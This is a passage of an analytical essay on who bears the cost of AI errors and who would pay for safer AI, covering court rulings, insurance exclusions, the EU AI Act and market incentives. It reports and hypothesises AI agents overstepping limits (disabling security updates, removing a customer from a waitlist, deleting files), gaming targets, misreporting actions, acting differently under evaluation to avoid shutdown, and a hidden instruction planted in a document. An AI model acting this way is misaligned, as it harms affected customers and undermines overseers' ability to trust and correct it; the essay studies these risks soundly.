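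The case may not have involved generative AI. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) uses it as the leading example of liability for hallucinations, but Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. It may have been an older kind of program that returned a badly written stock answer. The legal rule doesn't depend on the technology, but this uncertainty makes the case poor evidence of how often language models cost companies money.

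Few disputes like Moffatt's would leave a public record. Air Canada had offered a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill, and if Moffatt had accepted it and dropped the matter, there would have been no ruling. The ruling took 15 months, over a loss of about $650, and most customers would presumably have given up much earlier. A company facing a larger claim can settle and ask for confidentiality. The small number of rulings against deployers is therefore compatible with either few or many harmful errors.

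### Does a warning help?

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Two rulings conflict on whether this notice protects the company, and both defendants develop the service as well as supply it.

In May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a gun-rights organisation was suing the radio host Mark Walters for embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the answer.

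On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the sources they cited made that connection (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google planned to appeal, according to Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, so the ruling may be overturned.

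The law differs between Germany and the US state of Georgia, and the readers were in different situations too. The journalist in Walters was testing an answer he doubted, whereas someone who reads a confident summary at the top of a search page may never open the sources. A customer who asks an airline's assistant about its fares is more like the search user. I therefore expect a general warning to give limited protection to a company that deploys AI, though this is a guess from a handful of rulings in different countries.

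Heaton also cites an essay on the Munich case by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, because a company that hired people to write the same summaries would be liable for their mistakes. Google both built the model and published its output, so nobody had to decide how to divide liability between a supplier and a deployer. When a retailer uses another company's model, that division depends mostly on the contract.

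### What suppliers agreed to pay for

In autumn 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each offered business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them and pay their legal bills if a copyright owner sued over what the AI produced. Companies had been asking about this risk. In Cisco's 2024 survey, 69% of respondents named threats to their legal and intellectual property rights as a risk, and 68% named disclosure of information.

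The promises had conditions. Microsoft required customers to use the filters built into its products and not to try to generate infringing material. OpenAI's terms excluded cases in which the customer:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe;
- had switched off or ignored safety or citation features;
- had altered the output or combined it with other companies' products;
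- had no right to use the material it put in; or
- faced a trademark claim over its use of the output in trade.

The exclusion for altered output could matter a good deal in practice. A marketing department that generates a picture, crops it and adds a slogan has modified the output and may have lost its protection, even though it bought the tool for this kind of work.

These indemnities are the clearest case of buyers' worries leading suppliers to accept a cost. They cover only the copyright risk that worried buyers, not false statements, leaks or unwanted actions. A developer can influence copyright risk through its choice of training data and filters, and it can argue the same legal defence for every customer. It has no such control over whether an airline's chatbot quotes the right fare, so it has much less reason to offer to pay when the fare is wrong.

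### Insurers write AI out of general policies

For most of this period, a company that had to pay for an AI error could claim the cost on its ordinary insurance, because those policies didn't mention AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding cyber losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber policies. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) sees the same pattern developing faster with AI.

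Insurers' main fear is many identical claims at once. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line. If badly calibrated, it can pass an entire defective run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of claims. Insurers also have little loss history to estimate how often this happens.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard American policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them:

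| Form | Policy it attaches to | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". A chatbot clearly meets this definition. Lyons's vision system might not, since it only passes or rejects parts, but an insurer could argue that "reject" is a response.

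The meaning of "arising out of" can also be disputed. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. If a site manager uses a chatbot to summarise an accident report, the summary omits a loose guard rail, and a visitor later falls, the insurer may refuse the whole claim because of the summary, even though the rail and the manager also contributed.

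The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, written for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It rules out coverage for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, so it would also apply to ordinary prediction models and to AI used by the insured company's suppliers.

### How far the exclusions have spread

Most American insurers must file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own versions by April 2026. A review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, so regulators in nearly every state have allowed at least some of these exclusions.

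Despite the article's title, the total counts records in regulators' files, not customers' policies. It averages about 48 records per state, and a few large groups could have produced many of them. For example, an insurance group with five licensed subsidiaries, each filing three forms in 49 states, would account for 735. After filing a form, an insurer may attach it to every policy, a few risky ones or none.

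In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that uptake was still unclear and might stay so until policies came up for renewal. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, said insurers were interested, but that they always are when Verisk introduces a new endorsement. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that in September most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies, and most clients hadn't checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). A co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, had earlier predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, which was evidently too high.

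The ISO forms take little coverage away from deployers for the most common kind of AI error. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would rarely have paid for a wrong fare or an invented discount, which costs the customer only money. Errors and omissions (E&O) policies cover financial harm from mistakes in a company's services, so exclusions in those policies would hurt a company with a customer chatbot more than the ISO forms do. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists several other policies that may still cover AI losses, including cyber policies for privacy breaches and some business interruptions, and directors' cover for claims that a company exaggerated its AI.

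An exclusion shows that an insurer can't price a risk, but it doesn't show that losses have been large. An insurer also loses little business by excluding AI if its rivals do the same, because customers can't get better cover elsewhere. Keeping AI cover and charging more for it would be stronger evidence, because the insurer would have had to estimate the size of the risk.

### Policies that cover AI errors

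A few sellers do offer such cover. Testudo arranges policies through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and planned to launch at the end of 2025. Its policy covers other people's financial losses from errors and misstatements in AI output, claims of defamation or infringement, injury and property damage, and unintended disclosure of protected information. It is a "claims-made" policy, so it pays only for claims brought during the policy period. If a chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer in March and the policy lapses in June, the policy doesn't cover a lawsuit the customer files in September.

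Testudo's policy is meant for companies that use a supplier's generative AI in their own operations, such as in a customer service chatbot. It does not yet cover developers, or suppliers that adapt a general-purpose model for a particular application, which Testudo thinks ordinary technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies should cover. Testudo also promises not to audit customers invasively, which makes the policy easier to sell but means it learns less about how carefully each customer tests its AI.

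Armilla, a Canadian company that also works through Lloyd's, took another approach in 2025. It assessed a system before insuring it, and its policy paid if the system later performed worse than in the assessment. If a chatbot gave correct answers 98% of the time when assessed and still does, the policy wouldn't pay for its errors, so the deployer would have to compensate a misled customer itself.

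American companies may have trouble finding either kind of policy through their usual channels. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported in August that no "admitted" product replaced the excluded cover. Admitted products come from insurers that a state has licensed and whose policies it oversees. Lloyd's policies generally reach American buyers through a separate market for unusual risks, where policy wording is less regulated.

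### One wrong answer, and who pays for it

Like other companies, the invented home insurer buys insurance against its own mistakes. Suppose the customer its assistant misinformed about burst pipes faces a $30,000 repair bill, and the insurer refuses to pay.

If a court follows the reasoning in Moffatt, the policyholder can easily show that the insurer owed her a duty of care and that the assistant's answer was false. The insurer can argue that it was careful if its records show that it tested the assistant against its policy wording every week. Air Canada offered no evidence of care. Reliance may be the hardest point for her to prove, because she must show that she would have acted differently had she known the truth, for example by turning off the water. The insurer can also produce the contract, which Air Canada failed to do, and it might win if the policy states that only a signed amendment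 can change its terms. The rest of this example assumes that the insurer loses, and it excludes lawyers' fees.

The insurer then asks the developer of the model to pay. The developer's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, so it doesn't apply. Standard terms for these services usually cap the developer's liability at a year's fees. If the insurer paid $60,000 in fees last year, it could recover the full $30,000, but only if the developer broke the contract. The terms usually also warn that output may be wrong, in which case one wrong answer doesn't break the contract.

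The general liability policy is a poor fit because water damaged the floor, while the assistant only misdescribed the customer's coverage. An ISO exclusion would rule out any remaining argument for coverage under that policy. The E&O policy fits much better, since giving a customer wrong information about her policy is an ordinary professional mistake. But if the insurer renewed the E&O policy with an absolute exclusion like Berkley's, the policy pays nothing.

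That leaves a policy for AI errors, if the insurer bought one. Suppose it has a limit of $1 million and a deductible of $25,000, which the buyer pays on each claim. One claim would be a minor problem, but the insurer's position would change if the assistant gave the same answer to forty customers and they all suffered the same loss.

| Situation | Total owed to customers | AI policy pays | Home insurer pays |
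|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, no AI policy | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| One customer, AI policy | $30,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Forty customers, no AI policy | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| Forty customers, policy treats them as one claim | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Forty customers, policy treats them as forty claims | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

With forty claims, the home insurer pays the deductible forty times and collects only $5,000 on each. If the repeated error counted as one claim, it would collect $800,000 more. Liability policies often have a clause that groups related claims, but insurers wrote those clauses with human mistakes in mind, and courts have had little time to apply them to a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer all month.

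## Who is likely to pay for safer AI in business use

The home insurer that gave forty customers the same wrong answer now has good reason to spend money on its claims assistant. It could pay staff to read the answers before customers see them, buy software that checks each answer against the policy wording, or switch to a more reliable model. Only switching models gives a developer a reason to train its models differently, so a company can spend heavily on AI risk without making any model safer.

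### Security budgets

Most large companies have a security department with its own budget, so work on an AI risk is easiest to fund when the risk looks like a security problem. No reliable total exists for spending on AI controls, because official surveys cover whether firms use AI but not this spending, and company accounts rarely list it separately.

Dialectica's *The Market for AI Governance and ISO 42001 Adoption*, a commercial estimate, puts the worldwide market for AI governance at $197.9 million in 2024. It forecasts growth of 49.2% a year, to $6.63 billion by 2034, but ten years at that rate would give about $10.8 billion. The 2024 figure looks too small. McKinsey's trust survey has a category for organisations that invest at least $25 million in responsible AI, and eight such organisations would account for Dialectica's entire 2024 market. Dialectica may be counting only products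 sold as AI governance, while companies may also count salaries, training and ordinary security work.

McKinsey found that organisations in the $25 million category of responsible AI spending had better controls and were far more likely to credit AI with more than 5% of their operating profit. It concluded that such spending helps companies get value from AI. But a company that can spend that much is probably large and already earning money from AI, so the profits may have paid for the controls.

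In the same survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents called security and risk the top barrier to scaling up agents. Security spending can therefore help these companies do so, which makes it easier to approve than spending that only prevents losses. It pays for access limits, monitoring and defences against attackers. A security team would want to stop the claimant's hidden instruction in white type, but it would have little reason to examine valid claims that the assistant had permission to close.

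### Regulators

The EU's AI Act sets the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies that deploy these systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs and assign a competent person to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The table combines dates from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

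| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses; duty to address staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency towards people who deal with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
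| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

High-risk systems that go on the market before the rules start will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. For example, a recruitment firm's screening tool would be exempt if it first went on sale in November 2027, but not if it first went on sale in January 2028. Earlier systems intended for public authorities must still comply, but have until August 2030.

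The home insurer's assistant would probably never count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not home insurance claims. The insurer does have a duty regarding its staff's AI literacy, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that this duty survived the Omnibus. However, the EU weakened the duty, which used to require companies to ensure sufficient AI literacy as far as they could and now requires them to support its development.

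Law still influences how companies describe their policies. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, summarised by Morrison (2026) in *AI Governance*, 53% said their company aligned its AI governance with the EU AI Act, 51% with American state rules and 70% with NIST's voluntary framework. McKinsey's trust survey found that the perceived influence of some regulatory frameworks had declined. That survey began in December 2025, a month after the European Commission proposed the delay, so companies may already have been relaxing, though the survey doesn't establish the reason.

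### Advice from the cyber agencies

Official advice on agents covers misalignment more directly than the law on deployers does. In May 2026 the American agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). In one example, an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require a reboot. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations and may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down.

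The agencies advise developers to use adversarial testing to find agents that exploit loopholes, and to build security constraints into training alongside performance goals. They advise vendors and operators to limit agents' permissions, keep human approval for consequential steps and monitor everything agents do. Operators can also consult the advice to developers when choosing a product. The agencies recommend that all organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance advises companies to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment ahead of efficiency.

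Companies are not legally required to follow the guidance, though ignoring it might count against them in court. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) recommends building "defensible records of risk mitigation". An operator can produce such records by following the guidance's advice for operators, without asking its developer for anything. CISA's short announcement (2026) has the same emphasis. Its recommendations concern access, oversight and monitoring, and it mentions "emergent behaviors" but not deception or misaligned goals.

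### Insurers

Insurers can make cover depend on precautions. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020 and 2021, many cyber insurers refused companies that hadn't set up multi-factor login. Few insurers set such conditions for AI, and many are excluding it from general policies instead. Of the two specialist sellers, Armilla tested a system before insuring it, while Testudo promised not to audit its customers invasively. There is little evidence of stricter underwriting conditions.

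A test like Armilla's would give companies a reason to pay for accuracy they can measure. To offer discounts for anything else, insurers would need enough claims data to learn which precautions reduce losses. Premiums would still understate the cost of severe harm because every policy has a limit. If the limit is $1 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the AI causes $1 million of damage or $50 million. Premiums would also leave out harm to people who never file a claim, since the insurer loses nothing in those cases.

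### Large customers and their conditions

Corporate customers could refuse to buy from suppliers with unsafe AI, but few seem to make this a priority. In the Conference Board survey, 63% of companies had a company-wide framework or principles for AI. They applied these mainly through internal governance (53%), staff training (53%) and system design (44%), and less often through supplier standards.

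A customer without time to question every supplier could ask for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for managing AI, according to Estonia's standards body (EVS, *ISO/IEC 42001*). It is unclear how widely companies have adopted it. *ISO Survey 2024* (Global STD, 2025) reports 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001. Even a 2024 count would be a poor guide to current demand, because ISO published its requirements for the bodies that certify companies under the AI standard only in July 2025 (ISO, 2025).

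An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's system for managing AI. The home insurer could earn one by assigning responsibilities, recording its risks and reviewing incidents, and still rent the same model. These steps might help the insurer notice that valid claims were disappearing. A customer couldn't learn from the certificate whether the model tends to cheat on targets.

Few companies buy as much as the US government. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft came after the government's public break with Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In June GSA retitled it *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence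 Systems*.

Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes GSA's revised clause as covering data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. The clause was still a proposal in July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins reviewed it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). If it takes effect, contractors will have a strong reason to protect government data, but it is much less clear whether it would push anyone towards models that behave better.

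### Competition among AI vendors

Developers respond when many buyers want the same thing, as they did when they made promises about data and copyright. Buyers can write those promises into contracts and hold suppliers to them.

Management professors Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that market incentives, including what buyers reward, help determine the direction of technology alongside regulation. They also warn that regulating AI too strictly would reduce experimentation.

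Buyers could already favour models that behave better, because models differ widely in tests such as Li and colleagues' simulated workplaces. But few companies seem to make such tests a priority, judging by the small share of VentureBeat's respondents who chose safety and policy evaluation.

### The case that self-interest will pay for alignment

When an AI agent exceeds its authority, it usually does so inside its owner's systems, where it may delete files or spend the owner's money. Owners therefore have a reason to pay more for agents that do what they should. To compete for that money, developers have to make their models follow people's intentions more reliably, so work on misalignment would get funding even if buyers had never heard the term.

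In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support parts of this argument. They argue that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work, so developers have to offer reliability to sell into that market. They also credit alignment work with helping to make language models commercially usable. They expect companies to give AI important tasks only after it has done well on less important ones, which would expose many badly behaved systems early.

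Some companies already work this way. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that the cloud company AWS held with 154 executives. AWS recommends requiring human approval for an agent's actions at first and giving the agent more freedom only once it has proved reliable, an approach its report compares to "probation for a new hire".

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies some alignment research that could pay for itself. Interpretability tools, which help people see what is happening inside a model, can help engineers design and debug a product as well as spot deception. According to the essay, businesses that sell testing and security services around AI systems are less promising, because these services don't feed directly into the product that earns the money.

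The argument is convincing for failures that the owner notices and pays for, but there are three objections to it, about outsiders, hidden aims and cheaper substitutes.

### When someone else bears the harm

In August 2026, an AI assistant helped its user book gym classes in Australia earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user hadn't explicitly approved this, but got what they wanted. The customer removed from the waiting list lost out, and had no say in which assistant the user chose.

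The home insurer's assistant creates a stronger incentive problem. Suppose it handles 20,000 small claims a year and wrongly closes 1% of them, or 200 claims worth $3,000 each. If a quarter of those customers complain, the insurer pays their 50 claims, plus, say, $200 each in handling costs, and keeps the $450,000 it owes the other 150. A model that closed no valid claims would save the insurer $10,000 in handling costs, but the insurer would have to pay that $450,000. An honest manager would still want the better model, but would have no financial reason to buy it.

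Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *Adam Smith meets AI doomers*, another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of a noisy bakery. Its customers might prefer a town with quiet bakeries, but one purchase hardly affects the noise, so they buy the cheaper bread. The problem is worst for the largest harms. Specialists consulted by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, if companies and governments carry on as usual. No deployer could pay for more than a tiny part of a catastrophe that cost over $100 billion, so even a company that knew its share of the risk would have too little financial reason to reduce it.

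Market incentives can favour safety where people can trace the harm and the law makes clear who is liable, as with aviation and self-driving cars, according to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Social media lacks those conditions. If a regulator fined the insurer and ordered it to reopen the 150 claims, the better model would be worth buying. Disclosure rules can help too. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the UK made them report those emissions.

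These examples suggest that self-interest can lead a company to pay for safer AI once the law has made it responsible for the harm. A customer who was promised the wrong fare can prove it, as Moffatt did. It is harder for a customer to know that an agent moved her down a list, and harder still for anyone to trace a small share of a very large harm to one company's purchase.

### Aims that buyers can't inspect

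A buyer can measure how often a chatbot misstates the company's policies, but it can't tell whether an agent follows instructions because it is aligned or because it expects to be checked. The cyber agencies' warning about behaviour during evaluations applies here, because a model that behaves well only when tested could pass a customer's trial, and the customer would pay the same price as for one that always behaves well.

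In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell. A developer that spends money to make its model trustworthy when nobody is watching may likewise find that customers won't pay extra for it.

Competition between AI agents may help even when their aims are hidden. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* applies the economics of delegation, in which a principal hires an agent who knows things the principal doesn't. The agent can use that advantage to extract "rents", such as extra pay or an easier job. If several otherwise identical agents compete, the principal can choose the one with the smallest incentive problem, and copying an AI is much easier than training another worker. But according to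 the essay, economists have barely begun to study how AI agents might extract rents.

Choosing that way also requires some sign of which agent has the smallest flaw. Five copies of one model would have the same hidden flaw, and models from different developers may share flaws if their training is similar. If the agents share a flaw, an auction between them would mostly select the cheapest.

Better inspection would be a more direct solution. Interpretability tools could give buyers evidence about a model's aims if developers let outsiders use them. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency and auditing requirements, as well as legal protection for safety researchers. They note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that even people who disagree about how dangerous AI is tend to support such measures. As of that 2026 essay, the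 US federal government had taken no concrete action on them. Until buyers have evidence about a model's aims, they will mainly reward good behaviour they can see.

### Fences around an unchanged model

Security staff can deal with an agent they don't trust more cheaply by restricting it. AWS recommends setting the limits outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". Companies can buy such controls without asking a developer to change anything.

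Some researchers think this is often the right place for the money. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, and resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected part. In the earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that a model needs a lot of personal information about its user to judge their intentions, and that giving it this access creates new security risks.

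Restricting and supervising agents costs money and makes them less useful. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one. That takes about 83 hours of work a day, which at $40 an hour costs $833,000 over 250 working days. If a better model let the company check only one action in ten, it would save $750,000 a year and would gladly pay the developer part of that. The cost of supervision therefore creates demand for reliable models.

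This reply works well for ordinary errors but is more troubling for hidden misalignment, because the saving comes from removing human checks. A company that sees a year of good results might cut its reviews by 90% and then be less likely to catch a model that behaves well only under supervision. Worryingly, VentureBeat's July survey found that the companies most likely to be removing human review were those whose agents had passed tests and then failed a customer.

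Access restrictions can also fail, as the misconfigured connection in the Claude tests showed. After a few such failures, a company might pay for a model less inclined to exploit them. It might equally hire better network engineers, which could be cheaper and would solve its immediate problem.

### What a deployer can do, and what it must ask for

The four problems below all come from the invented home insurer. The insurer can reduce each one, but only the developer can change the disposition behind it. (A deployer with skilled engineers could retrain a model whose developer lets customers modify it, but few insurers would want to.)

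| Problem | What the insurer can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy term | Make the assistant quote the policy; check answers | Train the model to admit when it doesn't know |
| Hidden instruction in a claimant's document | Block access to other customers' files | Train the model to distinguish its operator's instructions from text it reads |
| Valid claims closed to meet a target | Change the target; review a sample of closed claims | Stop rewarding models in training for reaching targets by cheating |
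| Open files deleted and recorded as duplicates | Remove permission to delete; keep logs the agent can't edit | Find out why the model made a false record, and train against it |

A demand from the insurer could reach the developer through a contract, the buyer's choice of vendor or the law. Contracts work well for promises about data, because the two sides can say precisely what the developer must not do. A clause such as "The model shall not be misaligned" would be much harder to enforce. A buyer could instead demand a low violation rate on an agreed test, such as the workplace simulations of Li and colleagues.

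Even a perfect score would leave a lot of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, but its true violation rate in those simulations could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. If the insurer's assistant faced 1,000 similar conflicts a month and behaved as it did in the simulations, it might break the rules up to 37 times a month. A developer could also train its model to pass the specific test in the contract. And an insurer paying $60,000 a year has little power to negotiate special terms with one of the largest AI companies.

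Choosing another vendor takes no negotiation, and a small company can do it as easily as a large one if it hasn't built everything around one model. But a developer that loses 500 customers may not know whether they left because of price, speed, reliability or an incident in the news. To push developers towards better alignment, many buyers would have to use the same public tests and tell developers that they did.

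Law can regulate the developer directly, without relying on buyers. Since August 2025, the EU has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society. A voluntary code that helps developers comply lists loss of control over AI as one of those risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. A national authority would supervise the insurer's assistant, because the insurer built it on another company's model. By late July, the Future of Privacy Forum listed only eight member states that had told the Commission whom to contact about such supervision, three of them provisionally.

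The specialists consulted by Saeri and colleagues held governments, regulators and standards bodies, along with developers, most responsible for AI risks. Only 15% of the general-purpose developers in the company sample publicly acknowledged the risk of misalignment, while 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination. These figures don't measure research spending, and the sample leaves out some leading developers because they aren't listed companies. But the figures do suggest that customers and investors are not yet pressing the listed developers to discuss misalignment.

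### Which worries lead to spending

A company that calls a risk relevant may still do little about it. In McKinsey's latest trust survey, for nearly every risk, fewer respondents said their company was mitigating it than said it was relevant. The gap was especially wide for personal privacy and intellectual property.

Suppliers' promises to cover some copyright claims may explain part of the gap for intellectual property. A shortage of skills may explain more of the general pattern. Nearly 60% of respondents to the trust survey named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI, up from about 50% a year earlier. A larger budget might not help them much if they lack people who know what to buy.

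Concern seems more likely to lead to spending when it blocks something a company wants to do. Security worries hold back the use of AI agents, and PwC's respondents named reliability as a reason for not letting agents defend their networks. Accountability also seems to matter. Organisations with someone clearly responsible for AI trust averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level scale, compared with 1.8 for those without. Companies that have experienced harm from AI are also more likely to mitigate its risks.

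Broad expressions of concern are poor predictors of who will pay for safer AI. KPMG's 75% "somewhat or greatly concerned" could include both a company about to spend millions on security and one with no plans to spend anything. Allianz's ranking shows which dangers managers consider most important, but not what they will pay to reduce them. AI warnings in annual reports reveal little about either. Even planned budgets can mislead. PwC's figures, for example, combine spending on AI tools for defense with spending to protect a company's own AI.

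These comparisons are all between different companies at one moment, so they can't show that worry came before the spending. Researchers could test this by asking the same companies about their concerns one year and examining their spending the next, with separate entries for staff checks, security tools, model testing and the choice of a more expensive model. Only the last two would indicate much about whether companies were paying for better-behaved AI rather than better protection from it.
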